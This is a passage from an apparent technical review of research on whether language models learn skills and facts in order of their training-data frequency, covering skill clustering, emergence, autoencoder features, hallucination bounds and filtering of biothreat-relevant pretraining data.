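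Wang and colleagues then changed the training data. They used a first training run to find passages in which many tokens were learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Then they returned to step 2,000 and continued training with more of these passages and fewer of those in which little was learned during that period. The validation loss fell about 11% faster, so matching the text to the stage of training sped up learning. The favoured passages differ from the others in many ways, though, so the experiment does not measure the effect of changing the frequency of one skill.

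### Many facts behind one date

It is harder to tell when a model learns a fact than when it learns a word, because most tests of facts combine many of them. Liu and colleagues included two such tests among their 91 tasks, one on the capitals of countries and one on their currencies, each with nearly 200 questions. The models generally passed these tests after learning to change letters to upper case or form plurals, and before they could do arithmetic in several steps.

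A single learning time for "capitals" combines the learning times of nearly 200 separate facts. The frequencies of these facts might vary by a factor of about 8,600, as those of country names do in the OLMo 2 corpus. If they do, and if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale and each fact needs the same number of exposures, the model learns the capitals one by one and needs about 15 times as much data to get 80% of them right as to get 50% right. A model that reached 50% after 20 billion tokens would then reach 80% after about 300 billion.

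Changing letters to upper case differs from naming capital cities because a model that has learned the rule can apply it to any word. Its accuracy could therefore rise quickly from 50% to 80%. Raising the pass mark from 50% to 80% could then put capital cities after upper-casing instead of before it in the order of learning, even if the model learned both tasks exactly as before.

The format of the test can also delay the date. Liu and colleagues showed the models worked examples and asked them to continue the pattern. A model that has already stored the capital of France will fail if it can't yet follow such a pattern, so roughly

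learning time in the test = the later of (time to store the fact, time to learn the format)

For common facts, the test format may well determine when a model first answers correctly. In that case, many common facts would appear to be learned at the same time, whatever their frequencies. A fairer comparison would record when each fact is learned, compare that with the number of times the model has seen it, and also test the fact in the form in which it usually appears in the training text.

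### The order of 91 tasks

Liu and colleagues tested their tasks on ten models from four families, ranging from 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training. Of the 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string or translating a word into French. The other 38 combine simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", which requires both the "-ing" form and capital letters.

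Copying came first in all the models, along with simple cases of working out whom a pronoun refers to. Changes of case came next, then changes to the form of a word, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. Most of the combined tasks and the harder reasoning tasks came last. With a pass mark of 80%, the rank correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93.

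Nine of the 45 pairs consist of models from the same family with the same training data. The average for the remaining 36 pairs is also 0.81, so shared data can't be the reason for the agreement. In fact, the size of a model seems to matter more than its data:

| OLMo 2 7B compared with | Training data | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | Different | 0.93 |
| Crystal 7B, trained on much more code | Different | 0.92 |
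| OLMo 2 13B | Same | 0.93 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Same | 0.80 |

The 7-billion-parameter model learned tasks in an order more similar to that of same-sized models trained on other data than to that of the smaller model in its own family, which was trained on the same data. If frequency alone set the order, the two models trained on the same data should have had the most similar orders. Some of the gap probably arises because small models never learn some of the tasks, but frequency does not predict that effect of size either.

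### Tasks and their components

If a model builds complex skills out of simple ones, it should learn a combined task no earlier than its components. This was true in 54 of 76 comparisons. In 19 others, the model learned the combined task before one of its components, and in three, before both.

If the combined task and its two components were learned in random order, the combined task would come last in about 25 of 76 cases and first in another 25. The actual results are much further in the expected direction, but they look slightly better than they should because the test counts ties as successes, and ties are common when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart.

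All three complete reversals involve finding the first letter, probably because the simple task is not really a component of the combined one. In Liu and colleagues' example of the simple task, the model has to find the first letter of "the cat went up the tree". In the combined task, it has to give the first letter of a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", in lower case. A model could well learn the combined task before the simple one.

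The model learned components before combinations, much as Michaud and colleagues found with parity tasks, but here nobody removed a component to test whether the model could still learn the combination. The model may also learn a combined task later simply because the task is rarer. Ordinary text contains "running" far more often than "RUNNING", and it hardly ever contains "gninnur".

### What counting the tasks could add

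Liu and colleagues did not count how often any of the tasks is useful in the training data, so the agreement between models has at least three possible explanations. The tasks may have similar relative frequencies in every corpus, their order of difficulty may be the same for every model, or some tasks may depend on others.

All three could produce the order that Liu and colleagues found. Copying helps with a great many predictions, because names and phrases recur within almost every document. It is also easy, and many other tasks require it. Reversing the letters of a word is rare and difficult, and it requires knowing how the word is spelled. Difficulty alone can produce a stable order, as it did in the arithmetic experiment, where the frequencies were equal.

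Amber and Crystal, which Liu and colleagues studied, could be used to test whether frequency explains differences in when models learn tasks. Both have 7 billion parameters and come from the same project, but Amber trained mostly on natural language and Crystal on a mixture with much more code. The rank correlation between them was 0.87. If frequency causes the remaining differences, Crystal should learn tasks that are more useful in code relatively early, and Amber those that are more useful in prose. Without counts of how often the tasks are useful in each corpus, the differences could just as well be noise from coarse checkpoints.

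Counting how often each task occurs in the corpus would be difficult, because how often a task's name appears is a poor guide to how often the task is used, and copying has no name to search for. It would require a program that marks the tokens each task helps to predict in a sample of the corpus.

Liu and colleagues used a model's internal activity to predict learning curves. They recorded the activity when the model answered a task correctly and used the average as the task's signature. Tasks with similar signatures tended to have similar learning curves. For 26 combined tasks, they estimated the whole curve from the curves of tasks with similar signatures, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model.

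This R² is a squared correlation, so it can be high even if the predicted accuracy is too high or too low throughout, as long as the curve has the right shape. The average error in accuracy was between 7 and 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks for the prediction, the error rose by about 13 points, which suggests that combining skills adds a difficulty of its own. The method can't replace a forecast from data, because it needs a model that has already learned the task.

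### A test with the names of concepts

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, compared frequency with the order in which models acquire abstract skills and found no relationship. They studied 1,270 concepts that people use to judge texts, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise or whether an imagined world is coherent. In their basic test, one model labels texts according to a concept, and another tries to infer the rule from the labels. The score depends on how well that rule reproduces the labels on new texts.

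The researchers compared 14 finished models, with 1.2 billion to 73 billion parameters, instead of checkpoints. They ranked the models on a capability scale using 240 simple judgments that a program can check. For each concept, they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results and took its midpoint as the capability level at which models acquire the concept.

Frequency was measured by looking up the words in each concept's name, and pairs of neighbouring words, in Dolma, a public corpus. If models acquire common concepts first, the correlation between frequency and the midpoint should be negative. It was +0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.09. A separate test on 37 concepts that models could recognise from the name alone also did not find the predicted effect. Among individual kinds of text, the correlation was −0.18 for press releases but slightly positive for humour and creative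 writing.

The frequency of a name is a particularly poor measure here, and Spangher and colleagues call it a coarse proxy. The two words in "active voice" are common and mostly appear in text unrelated to grammar, while training data is full of sentences in the active voice that don't name it. The count of the name is therefore little guide to how often the skill is used. Dolma is also only a stand-in for the 14 models' training data, most of which is not public.

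The midpoints are also uncertain. For 884 of the 1,270 concepts, results were still improving at the most capable model, so the top of the curve lies beyond the data. The estimated midpoint for "provide context and continuity" is 3.79 on the capability scale, while the best of the 14 models scores only 2.55. Errors in the midpoints would make any real correlation look weaker. Even accurate midpoints would order concepts by the capability they require, which may not match the order in which a single model learns them during training.

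## Looking for discrete skills inside language models

A program can count how often a corpus mentions Paris, but not how often predicting the next token requires continuing a numbered list. The characters "7." might start the next item in a list or end a sentence about a child's age.

A skill's use frequency may also depend on the model. One network might continue a list by adding one to the last number, while another might have memorised that "7" often follows "6". Researchers have therefore looked inside trained models for groups of predictions that rely on the same parameters. If each group corresponded to one skill, they could count how often the model uses that skill without naming it first. They could then test whether networks learn separate skills in order of use frequency, as the quantization model assumes.

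### Grouping predictions by their gradients

Michaud and colleagues tried this in 2023 on the smallest Pythia model, which has 70 million parameters. The gradient of a prediction shows how the loss on it would change if each parameter changed slightly. If two predictions rely on the same part of the network, their gradients should point in similar directions. The method has five steps:

1. Run the model on text it has not trained on, and keep the tokens to which it gives a probability above about 90%.
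2. Discard tokens that the model could simply copy, because the same three-token sequence appeared earlier in the passage. Choose 10,000 of the rest.
3. Compute the gradient for each token, leaving out the parameters that convert tokens to and from the network's internal activity. Scale all gradients to the same length, so that only their direction matters.
4. Measure the angle between every pair of gradients and convert it into a similarity between 0 and 1.
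5. Use a standard clustering algorithm to sort the tokens into a chosen number of groups, such as 400.

The share of tokens in a cluster is an estimate of how often the corresponding skill is used. Michaud and colleagues kept only well-predicted tokens because a model that predicts a token badly may not have learned a skill for it. They also expected well-predicted tokens to be more likely to depend on a single skill.

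In one cluster, the model continues a sequence of numbers. The correct tokens are different numbers, so the method did not group these predictions just because they have the same answer. In another, the model predicts a line break in text whose lines are all about the same length. Most clusters consist of predictions of a single token, but the model usually has a shared reason for predicting it. Not all clusters make sense, and the clusters don't show how the network makes its predictions.

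The method gave similar results on a model trained on simple children's stories. One cluster contained "time" after "Once upon a", and another contained commas after phrases like "One day". In a third, the model had to choose the right noun from those mentioned earlier in the story. The clusters vary a lot in how much the model has to learn, from a memorised phrase in the first to a fairly general ability in the third.

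The way the tokens were selected limits how well cluster sizes measure the frequency of skills. The selection excludes most copying, which is one of the most widely useful skills, and everything the smallest Pythia model can't do. A skill that helps with one prediction in a million will almost certainly not appear among 10,000 tokens. The method therefore covers common skills that a small model already has, but a forecast would mostly concern rarer skills that the model lacks.

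### Cluster sizes and the predicted power law

If use frequencies follow a power law, cluster sizes should too. Given Pythia's exponent of 0.083 for model size, the theory predicts that the size of a cluster falls with its rank k as k^(−1.08). Nobody knows the right number of clusters, so Michaud and colleagues tried many different numbers and measured the slope of the outer edge of the resulting curves of size against rank. Between ranks 100 and 1,000, they found an exponent of −1.24. They estimated the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the prediction.

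But this much uncertainty makes the test very weak. The theory depends on α, the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, and a margin of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44. If a model learned ten times as many skills, the loss it could still avoid would fall by 9% at the lower end of this range and by 64% at the upper end.

Michaud and colleagues also tested the method on multitask sparse parity, where they had set the frequencies themselves. The true exponent was −1.4, but the clusters gave about −1.1. If the language model's clusters have the same bias, the true exponent for language is around −1.5, further from the prediction. The bias may well be different for language, but this test gives no reason to trust the method to within 0.2.

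The predicted value is also uncertain. With the larger exponent that Barkeshli and colleagues found for Pythia, it would be about −1.16. The clusters fit that value slightly better, but not by enough to distinguish it from the original prediction.

### Sudden and gradual improvement

If a model either has a skill or lacks it, the loss on a token that depends on one skill should drop suddenly. Michaud and colleagues looked for such drops by comparing Pythia models of seven sizes on about 10 million tokens.

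The results were less clear-cut than for parity tasks, where the network had either solved a subtask or performed at chance on it. Losses close to zero were the most common, and larger models had more of them, but the remaining losses were spread over a wide range. The loss dropped abruptly from one model size to the next on some tokens, but on most it fell over several increases in size.

Michaud and colleagues borrow two terms from genetics to describe this. They call a prediction monogenic if it depends on one quantum, as cystic fibrosis depends on one gene, and polygenic if it depends on several. A polygenic prediction would improve a little each time the model learned one of these quanta, so its loss could fall gradually even though each quantum is either learned or not.

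Minniti and colleagues demonstrated this with tasks whose parts they knew. Each task combined two parities, and the answer was 0 only if both parities were 1. A network that has learned neither parity has a loss of at least 0.81 bits. Learning one parity lowers this minimum to half a bit, because that parity is 0 half of the time, and the answer is then 1 whatever the other parity is. In one run, the network learned one parity of a task by step 750 and the other by step 12,550. In between, its loss on the task stayed close to half a bit.

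The order in this example is also the opposite of what frequency would predict. The network learned a parity that was useful in only one task before it learned one that was useful in eight. But the first parity depended on a single bit and the second on three, so difficulty seems to have mattered more than frequency.

With many quanta instead of two, the steps would be too small to see, so it is hard to tell a polygenic prediction from one that really improves gradually. The abrupt drops are also ambiguous. Each Pythia model in the comparison has on average 2.6 times as many parameters as the next smaller one, so a fairly gradual improvement could happen entirely between two sizes. The comparison included only one model of each size, and Michaud and colleagues warned that some drops might be noise.

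Michaud later checked this with models trained from other random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's initial weights. In his 2026 essay on the quanta hypothesis, he reports that many of the apparent jumps turned into partial progress.

This removes much of the evidence for sudden learning that the original curves provided, but it doesn't rule sudden learning out. Suppose the average loss on a token is 8 bits for small models, 4 for medium ones and 0 for large ones. If all the medium models have a loss of about 4 bits, that suggests gradual learning. If half of them have a loss of 8 and half a loss of 0, each model either has the skill or lacks it, and which models have it depends on chance. The average is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires measuring how much the individual models differ.

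### Whether emergence depends on the metric

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argues that extrapolating from smaller models can't predict such abilities. If abilities do appear this way, that would support the idea that models learn skills all at once.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. For example, a test may give credit only if the whole answer is right. If an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, it passes with probability q^10:

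| Accuracy on each token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If an answer counts only when every token is correct, a model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50 to 95% seems to learn nothing until it reaches 70%, and then seems to learn the task rapidly. A metric that gives partial credit would show steady improvement throughout.

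This is a good objection to evidence from pass rates, but it applies less directly to the loss on a single token, which has no pass mark. Some of those curves dropped abruptly, although results with other seeds make them less convincing. The quantization model is also compatible with steady improvement on a task, because a task may need many quanta that a language model learns at different times. In this view, an ability seems to emerge suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several that are used about equally often.

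Michaud and colleagues nevertheless say that their riskiest assumption is probably that everything is learned in discrete units. They accept that treating learning as smooth might be simpler than assuming that most predictions depend on many hidden units. In his 2026 essay, Michaud also considers the weaker hypothesis that models learn only some skills discretely.

Frequency could predict learning times even if the weaker hypothesis is also false. In the model by Nam and colleagues, every skill improves along a smooth curve, and the time needed to learn it is still inversely proportional to its frequency. But without discrete skills, researchers would have no natural list of skills to rank by frequency, and the learning time would depend on an arbitrary threshold for counting a skill as learned.

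### Features for common and rare concepts

Researchers have since developed other ways to divide a model's knowledge into units, including the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to reconstruct a language model's internal activity by combining units called features, using only a few at a time from a large dictionary. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a city or a type of programming error.

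In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders of different sizes on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The larger autoencoders had features for rarer chemical elements. More generally, the rarer a concept was, the larger the autoencoder had to be to include a feature for it.

This resembles the quantization model, in which a larger network gets further down a list ordered by frequency, except that here the autoencoder grew while the language model stayed the same. So we can't tell from a feature that appears only in the largest dictionary when Claude learned the concept, or whether it learned common elements first.

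The autoencoder's own training would produce the pattern. If a missing feature causes one unit of error whenever its concept appears, and using the feature adds a smaller penalty λ, then including feature i reduces the average loss by pᵢ(1 − λ), where pᵢ is the frequency of the concept. An autoencoder with room for N features therefore minimizes its loss by using them for the N most common concepts. Studying what the language model learns first would require training autoencoders of the same size on its successive checkpoints.

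It is also unclear whether features are fixed, countable units. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, such as a feature for metals into separate features for iron and copper. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* gives some evidence that some features do not depend on the autoencoder's size. In tests on two large embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, larger autoencoders recovered a growing set of stable features. Some features also recurred when the training data or the embedding model changed.

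Even a stable feature is not necessarily a skill. Templeton and colleagues distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie, and actually lying. Similarly, a feature for a rare element shows that the model recognises the element, but not that it can answer questions about it.

### Breakthroughs hidden in the loss

Autoencoders describe a model at one moment, whereas *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* looks for skills throughout training. It also allows one token to depend on several skills.

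The method first finds directions in which the loss curves most steeply as the parameters change. A direction here is a particular combination of changes to many parameters. It then estimates how much movement in each direction contributed to the change in loss on each token:

change in loss ≈ sum over directions of (slope of the loss in that direction × distance moved)

A small correction accounts for the curvature. Finally, the method takes each direction separately and groups tokens whose loss changed similarly over time. A token that needs two skills can therefore belong to a group for each skill.

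The main test used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Carrying a one to the next column is a separate skill, but it doesn't stand out in the ordinary loss curves. When the researchers grouped tokens by those curves, carries made up at most 51% of any group. This is hardly better than choosing at random, since about half of random sums carry a one into the hundreds column. With the new method, carries made up 97% of the best group.

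This comparison favors the new method, because it produces a set of groups for each of up to 50 directions and the figure is for the best group. However, an older method with about as many chances, which used 50 individual parameters instead of directions, reached only 79%. Random directions reached 90%, so the choice of directions matters less for finding the skill than for finding when the model learned it. After the overall loss levelled off, 35.5% of the new method's groups still had a breakthrough, compared with 3% for random directions and none for the ordinary loss curves.

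The researchers also applied the method to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Most of the groups they could describe were grammatical, such as noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital of France". This is partly because the labelling relied on parts of speech and would miss most other kinds of skill.

These results don't show whether common skills are learned first, because the researchers did not compare when each breakthrough happened with how often the skill is useful. The size of each group would be a starting point for this comparison, although the method discards outliers and all tokens whose loss rises in the direction under study.

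A sudden drop in the loss can hide gradual learning. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) examined models whose loss on a task was still flat and found that they had already learned intermediate steps of the calculation. Removing individual features for these steps harmed performance, so the models needed them. A learning time based on the loss would here record when the model learned the last necessary part, after it had been learning the others for some time.

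### Quanta recovered from a training run

Minniti and colleagues compared frequency with learning time for units they found inside a model. They trained a small transformer to write numbers in English, for example turning 346 into "three hundred forty six". It had only 300 training examples, all below one million.

At each stage of training, they calculated how much the next update should improve the prediction of each word:

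expected improvement ≈ learning rate × (gradient for this word · average gradient for all words)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in the same direction. The results formed a table with a row for each predicted word and a column for each stage of training. They then approximated the table with a small number of units. Each unit either applies to a word or doesn't, and has a curve showing when it contributed to learning. They kept 13 units.

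To test whether these units captured what the transformer does, they built a smaller model from the units. It predicted the same next word as the transformer 85% of the time. It wrote 46% of the test numbers without mistakes, compared with 70% for the transformer, so the units capture much, but by no means all, of the transformer's behaviour. Only six of the 13 units matched a simple description well, such as "the output should end here".

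On examples not used to find them, the 13 strictly on-or-off units explained 45 to 53% of the variation in the table, depending on the layer. The same number of components without this restriction explained 75 to 79%. Some of the difference arises because the unrestricted components can also represent updates that make a prediction worse, which the 13 units cannot. Still, much of what the transformer learned did not fit into units that either apply to a word or don't.

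To study the order of learning, Minniti and colleagues divided the same training run more finely, into 22 units. They measured a unit's frequency by the share of predictions it applied to, and its complexity by how many parts of the network the relevant updates affected. Units learned later tended to be rarer. The correlation between learning time and the ratio of frequency to complexity was about −0.77, and it changed little when they divided the run more or less finely.

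Complexity alone predicted learning time about as well, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.87, so we can't tell from these figures how much frequency adds. All the units came from a single run of a small model on a task with a few simple rules, and Minniti and colleagues have not tried the method on ordinary text.

### Why the hypothesis is hard to refute

The quantization model can explain most of the results that seem to contradict it. If the loss on a token falls gradually, the prediction may be polygenic, meaning that it depends on several skills. If a model learns a common skill late, that skill may depend on a rarer one. If cluster sizes don't follow the predicted power law, the clustering may be inaccurate. Each explanation is plausible, and parity experiments have shown that polygenic predictions and prerequisite skills can occur. But in ordinary text, nobody can yet check independently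 which predictions are polygenic or which skills are prerequisites.

The methods for finding quanta don't solve this problem, because they assume part of the hypothesis. Gradient clustering assigns every token to exactly one cluster, as if each prediction relied on a single quantum, and it would return 400 clusters even if the model had no separate skills. The units in the number-writing model are all or nothing because Minniti and colleagues required them to be.

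To test the hypothesis convincingly, researchers would need to identify skills without assuming they are discrete, and count how often each one is useful without relying on when the model learned it. Michaud concedes in his 2026 essay that no clean experiment yet exists that could falsify the hypothesis.

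## What can be forecast from data statistics alone

As a forecast, the frequency claim comes down to dividing the exposure threshold τ by a skill's frequency p:

learning time in tokens ≈ τ / p

A forecaster can measure p before training starts, at least for words and names. The threshold τ usually comes from an earlier training run, and it carries over only if the new run has the same model size and design, the same optimiser and number format, and a similar mix of data. The data alone therefore cannot predict when a model will learn a skill, though they can predict the approximate order in which it will learn several. They can also help to predict the shape of the loss curve, a minimum error rate, and some of the things the model will not know.

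### How errors in the threshold affect dates and order

A fact that appears once in every 100 billion tokens will have appeared 10 times after 1 trillion tokens and 100 times after 10 trillion. When Lu and Zhang inserted facts into web text, most of the facts needed between 10 and 100 exposures, so the forecast for this one could be anywhere from 1 trillion to 10 trillion tokens. The fact would appear 39 times in OLMo 2's main training phase, so the model might learn it a quarter of the way through or not at all.

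On a logarithmic scale, the errors add up:

log(learning time) = log τ − log p

A count that is ten times too low therefore delays the forecast date as much as a threshold that is ten times too high. For two skills, the ratio of the learning times is

t₁ / t₂ = (τ₁ / τ₂) · (p₂ / p₁)

If both skills have the same threshold τ, it cancels out when their dates are compared. A forecaster who thinks τ is 100 when it is really 10 gets every date wrong by a factor of ten but still gets the order right.

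The order suffers only when thresholds differ between skills. Suppose that they follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 20% of facts needing fewer than 10 exposures and 80% needing fewer than 100, roughly as in Lu and Zhang's experiment. The chance of a reversal then depends on how far apart the frequencies are:

| How many times as common one fact is as the other | Chance that the model learns the rarer fact first |
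|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 10 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.02% |

For the same reason, the correlation between frequency and learning time depends on which skills a researcher tests. With these thresholds, the correlation (on logarithmic scales) is 0.89 if the frequencies are spread evenly over a ten-thousandfold range and 0.44 if they cover a tenfold range. In both cases, the predicted learning time for a single fact is typically off by a factor of about four. Frequency can therefore correlate strongly with learning time across a whole vocabulary and still give poor forecasts for individual words.

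Thresholds may also change systematically with frequency. In the parity experiment by Michaud and colleagues, learning time grew as p^(−0.81) instead of 1/p. A forecaster who measured τ on a common subtask and applied it to one 1,000 times rarer would predict a learning time 3.7 times too long. The predicted order would again be correct, because rarer subtasks still took longer.

### The shape of the loss curve

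Researchers have had more success forecasting the total loss than the learning of individual skills. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how fast the loss falls as the amount of data grows from two properties of the text. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as the distance between them grows. The other is how much easier the next token becomes to predict as more of the preceding text is available.

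The argument has four steps:

1. The strongest correlation between tokens n places apart shrinks as n^(−β).
2. In a dataset of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of around 1/√P. A model can detect a real correlation only if it is stronger than that, so the longest useful context grows as P^(1/(2β)).
3. With a context of n tokens, the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).
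4. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within its useful context, the length of that context determines the loss, and the avoidable loss falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both exponents on TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles:

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening of correlations, β | 0.88 | 0.94 |
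| Fall in uncertainty, γ | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| Predicted exponent for data, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Extra data needed to double the useful context | 3.4 times as much | 3.7 times as much |

They then trained small transformers on different amounts of each text. The measured exponents agreed with the predictions, within the uncertainties, over most of the range they tested. The theory also predicts how far to stretch the learning curves for different context lengths, horizontally and vertically, to make them coincide. In this more demanding check, the rescaled curves roughly coincided.

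Cagnetta and colleagues fitted nothing to the learning curves they were predicting, so their result is stronger evidence than the explanations that other theories give for exponents after the fact. But to get γ, they had to estimate the uncertainty from the losses of trained models, because there are far too many possible contexts to count how often each token follows each one. Models of several designs gave similar values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text. Still, predicting the curve for a new corpus would first require training at least one model well on it.

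The theory also predicts the slope of the curve but not its height. With an exponent of 0.185, a 10% error in the height changes the amount of data needed to reach a given loss by about 67%. The tests covered useful contexts of at most a few tens of tokens. In WikiText, the correlations weaken at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens, so the exponent might well change for larger datasets.

The formula implies that a model learns to use nearby text before distant text, though it includes neither word frequencies nor a list of skills. On TinyStories, learning to use a token 40 places back should take about 11 times as much data as learning to use one 10 places back. Wang and colleagues found such a trend when they measured when individual tokens were learned. A forecast based on both a skill's frequency and how much context it needs would probably be more accurate than one based on frequency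 alone.

### A correct curve with skills missing

A forecast could predict the loss curve perfectly and still be badly wrong about which skills the network learns. Michaud and colleagues derive the curve by assuming that a network learns quanta in order, from most to least frequently used. Michaud has calculated that the curve's exponent stays the same if the network instead permanently skips every M-th quantum.

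To see why, set the avoidable loss at the start of training to 1. If the network has gone through the first n quanta, two parts remain:

remaining loss = (1 − 1/M) · (use frequency of all quanta after the n-th) + M^(−(α+1))

The first part comes from quanta the network will still learn, and it falls as n^(−α), as before. The second part comes from all the quanta the network skips, and it stays constant. With α = 0.5 and every tenth quantum skipped, the second part is about 3% of the avoidable loss.

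A researcher who fits a power law with a free constant would count this 3% as irreducible loss and find exactly the predicted exponent, even though the model lacks a tenth of all skills, including some very common ones. The exponent would change only if the share of skipped skills differed between common and rare ones. Real networks are unlikely to skip common and rare skills at the same rate, but the calculation shows that the exponent reveals little about any particular skill.

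### Error rates from facts seen once

For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, counts in the training data can give a minimum error rate without any threshold. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves such a bound for base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no further training to make them helpful or cautious.

The argument starts from an estimate by Alan Turing. Suppose that a corpus contains a million statements of people's birthdays, and that 200,000 of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in the corpus. The larger the share of statements that appear only once, the more likely the next statement is to be about a new person. Turing used that share, here 20%, as his estimate of the probability. A model trained on the corpus has no information about the birthdays of people missing from it, so if it answers anyway it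 will nearly always be wrong.

Hutter's memorising learner makes errors in the same way. Turing's method estimates this error rate from the training data and does not require the true frequency of each feature.

With a probability of at least 99%, the bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of statements that appear once, N is the number of statements, and W is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the answers it favours and the share of the data those answers make up.

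Even if the model is perfectly calibrated, the corrections lower the bound in this example from 20% to about 8% with a million statements. With 100 million statements and the same share, they lower it only to 18%.

Several conditions limit what the bound can forecast:

- The facts must follow no pattern. A model can often guess a person's nationality from their name, but not their birthday.
- The model must be roughly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to ensure this, because a model that is systematically too confident or too cautious could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can change it. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" can escape the bound.
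- The questions must have the same distribution as the statements in the training data. In the example, the other 800,000 statements might concern 40,000 people with 20 mentions each. People mentioned once would then make up 20% of the statements but 83% of the people. A test that asked about everyone equally often would give a different error rate.

The proof also assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when these two assumptions fail, so the minimum should still hold.

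A lower limit can be far below the real error rate. Kalai and colleagues show that a calibrated model could get close to their bound, but only if it remembered every fact after a single exposure. Its threshold would then be one, whereas Lu and Zhang's models rarely learned facts in web text from eight exposures or fewer. In the birthday example, a model that needed 30 exposures would get almost every answer wrong, but the bound would still be 20% at most. A forecaster who knew the threshold τ could do better by counting the statements about facts with fewer than τ mentions.

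The bound is also only as reliable as the count of facts that appear once. An earlier version, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), raises the question of which facts, if any, appear only once in a corpus that covers most of the web. Copied pages and reworded statements would make the share of such facts hard to measure, just as they make other facts hard to count.

### Removing knowledge from the data

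If a fact never appears in the training data, p is zero and the formula predicts that the model will never learn it. Developers can use this by filtering the data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether such filtering could keep a model from acquiring knowledge relevant to biological weapons.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. They used a language model to list technical terms from about 24,000 biology papers. The stricter of two filters removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions on harmless biology used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

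When the filtered models had to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They scored about the same on general knowledge and common sense as a model trained on the full data. Always picking the longest of the four answers gets 46% of the original multiple-choice questions right, so the researchers used subsets where such shortcuts work less well.

To test whether the filtered models truly lacked the knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on the biology papers. The models resisted relearning over 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one such safeguard but had no effect on the filtered models. This fits the explanation that the safeguard only blocked access to stored knowledge, whereas the filtered models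 had never stored it.

The filtered models still did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer, so the filter had not removed their ability to use such knowledge. They had evidently learned to read scientific text from the other 92% of the documents. A filter can reduce the frequency of a fact to almost zero, but it can hardly do so for a skill useful throughout the corpus.

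O'Brien and colleagues also discuss two other studies in which removing toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up without such knowledge. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the grammar experiments, in which models learned a rare construction from related text after researchers removed every example of it.

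The formula also suggests that filtering has a weakness, which these experiments were too short to test. Suppose a model would normally learn a topic within 550 billion tokens. If a filter removes 99% of the relevant text and the threshold stays the same, the model needs 100 times as much data, or 55 trillion tokens. If the filter removes only 90%, the model needs 5.5 trillion, about 40% more than OLMo 2 processed in its main training phase. A filter that misses some of the text might therefore work in a short run and fail in a long one, unless the model forgets the remaining mentions as fast as it encounters them. Larger models can learn rarer facts, so they would need stricter filters.

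### Common skills that models learn late or never

Forecasts from frequency are least reliable for skills that are useful everywhere but hard to discover. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size that started from different random weights. They tested simple abilities, such as continuing a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text, and recorded when the correct token first became the model's most likely answer.

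Copying of this kind helps with predictions in almost every document, so a forecast based on frequency would place it early in every run. But models of the same size learned it at widely different times, and some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned it.

The obstacle was attention. To copy a sequence, a model has to find where it occurred before and attend to what came next. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that passed the test and inserted them into the checkpoint before it. Replacing the patterns of up to 16 attention heads (the units that each compute one pattern) recovered most of the missing performance. Zucchet and colleagues found a similar obstacle for planted facts.

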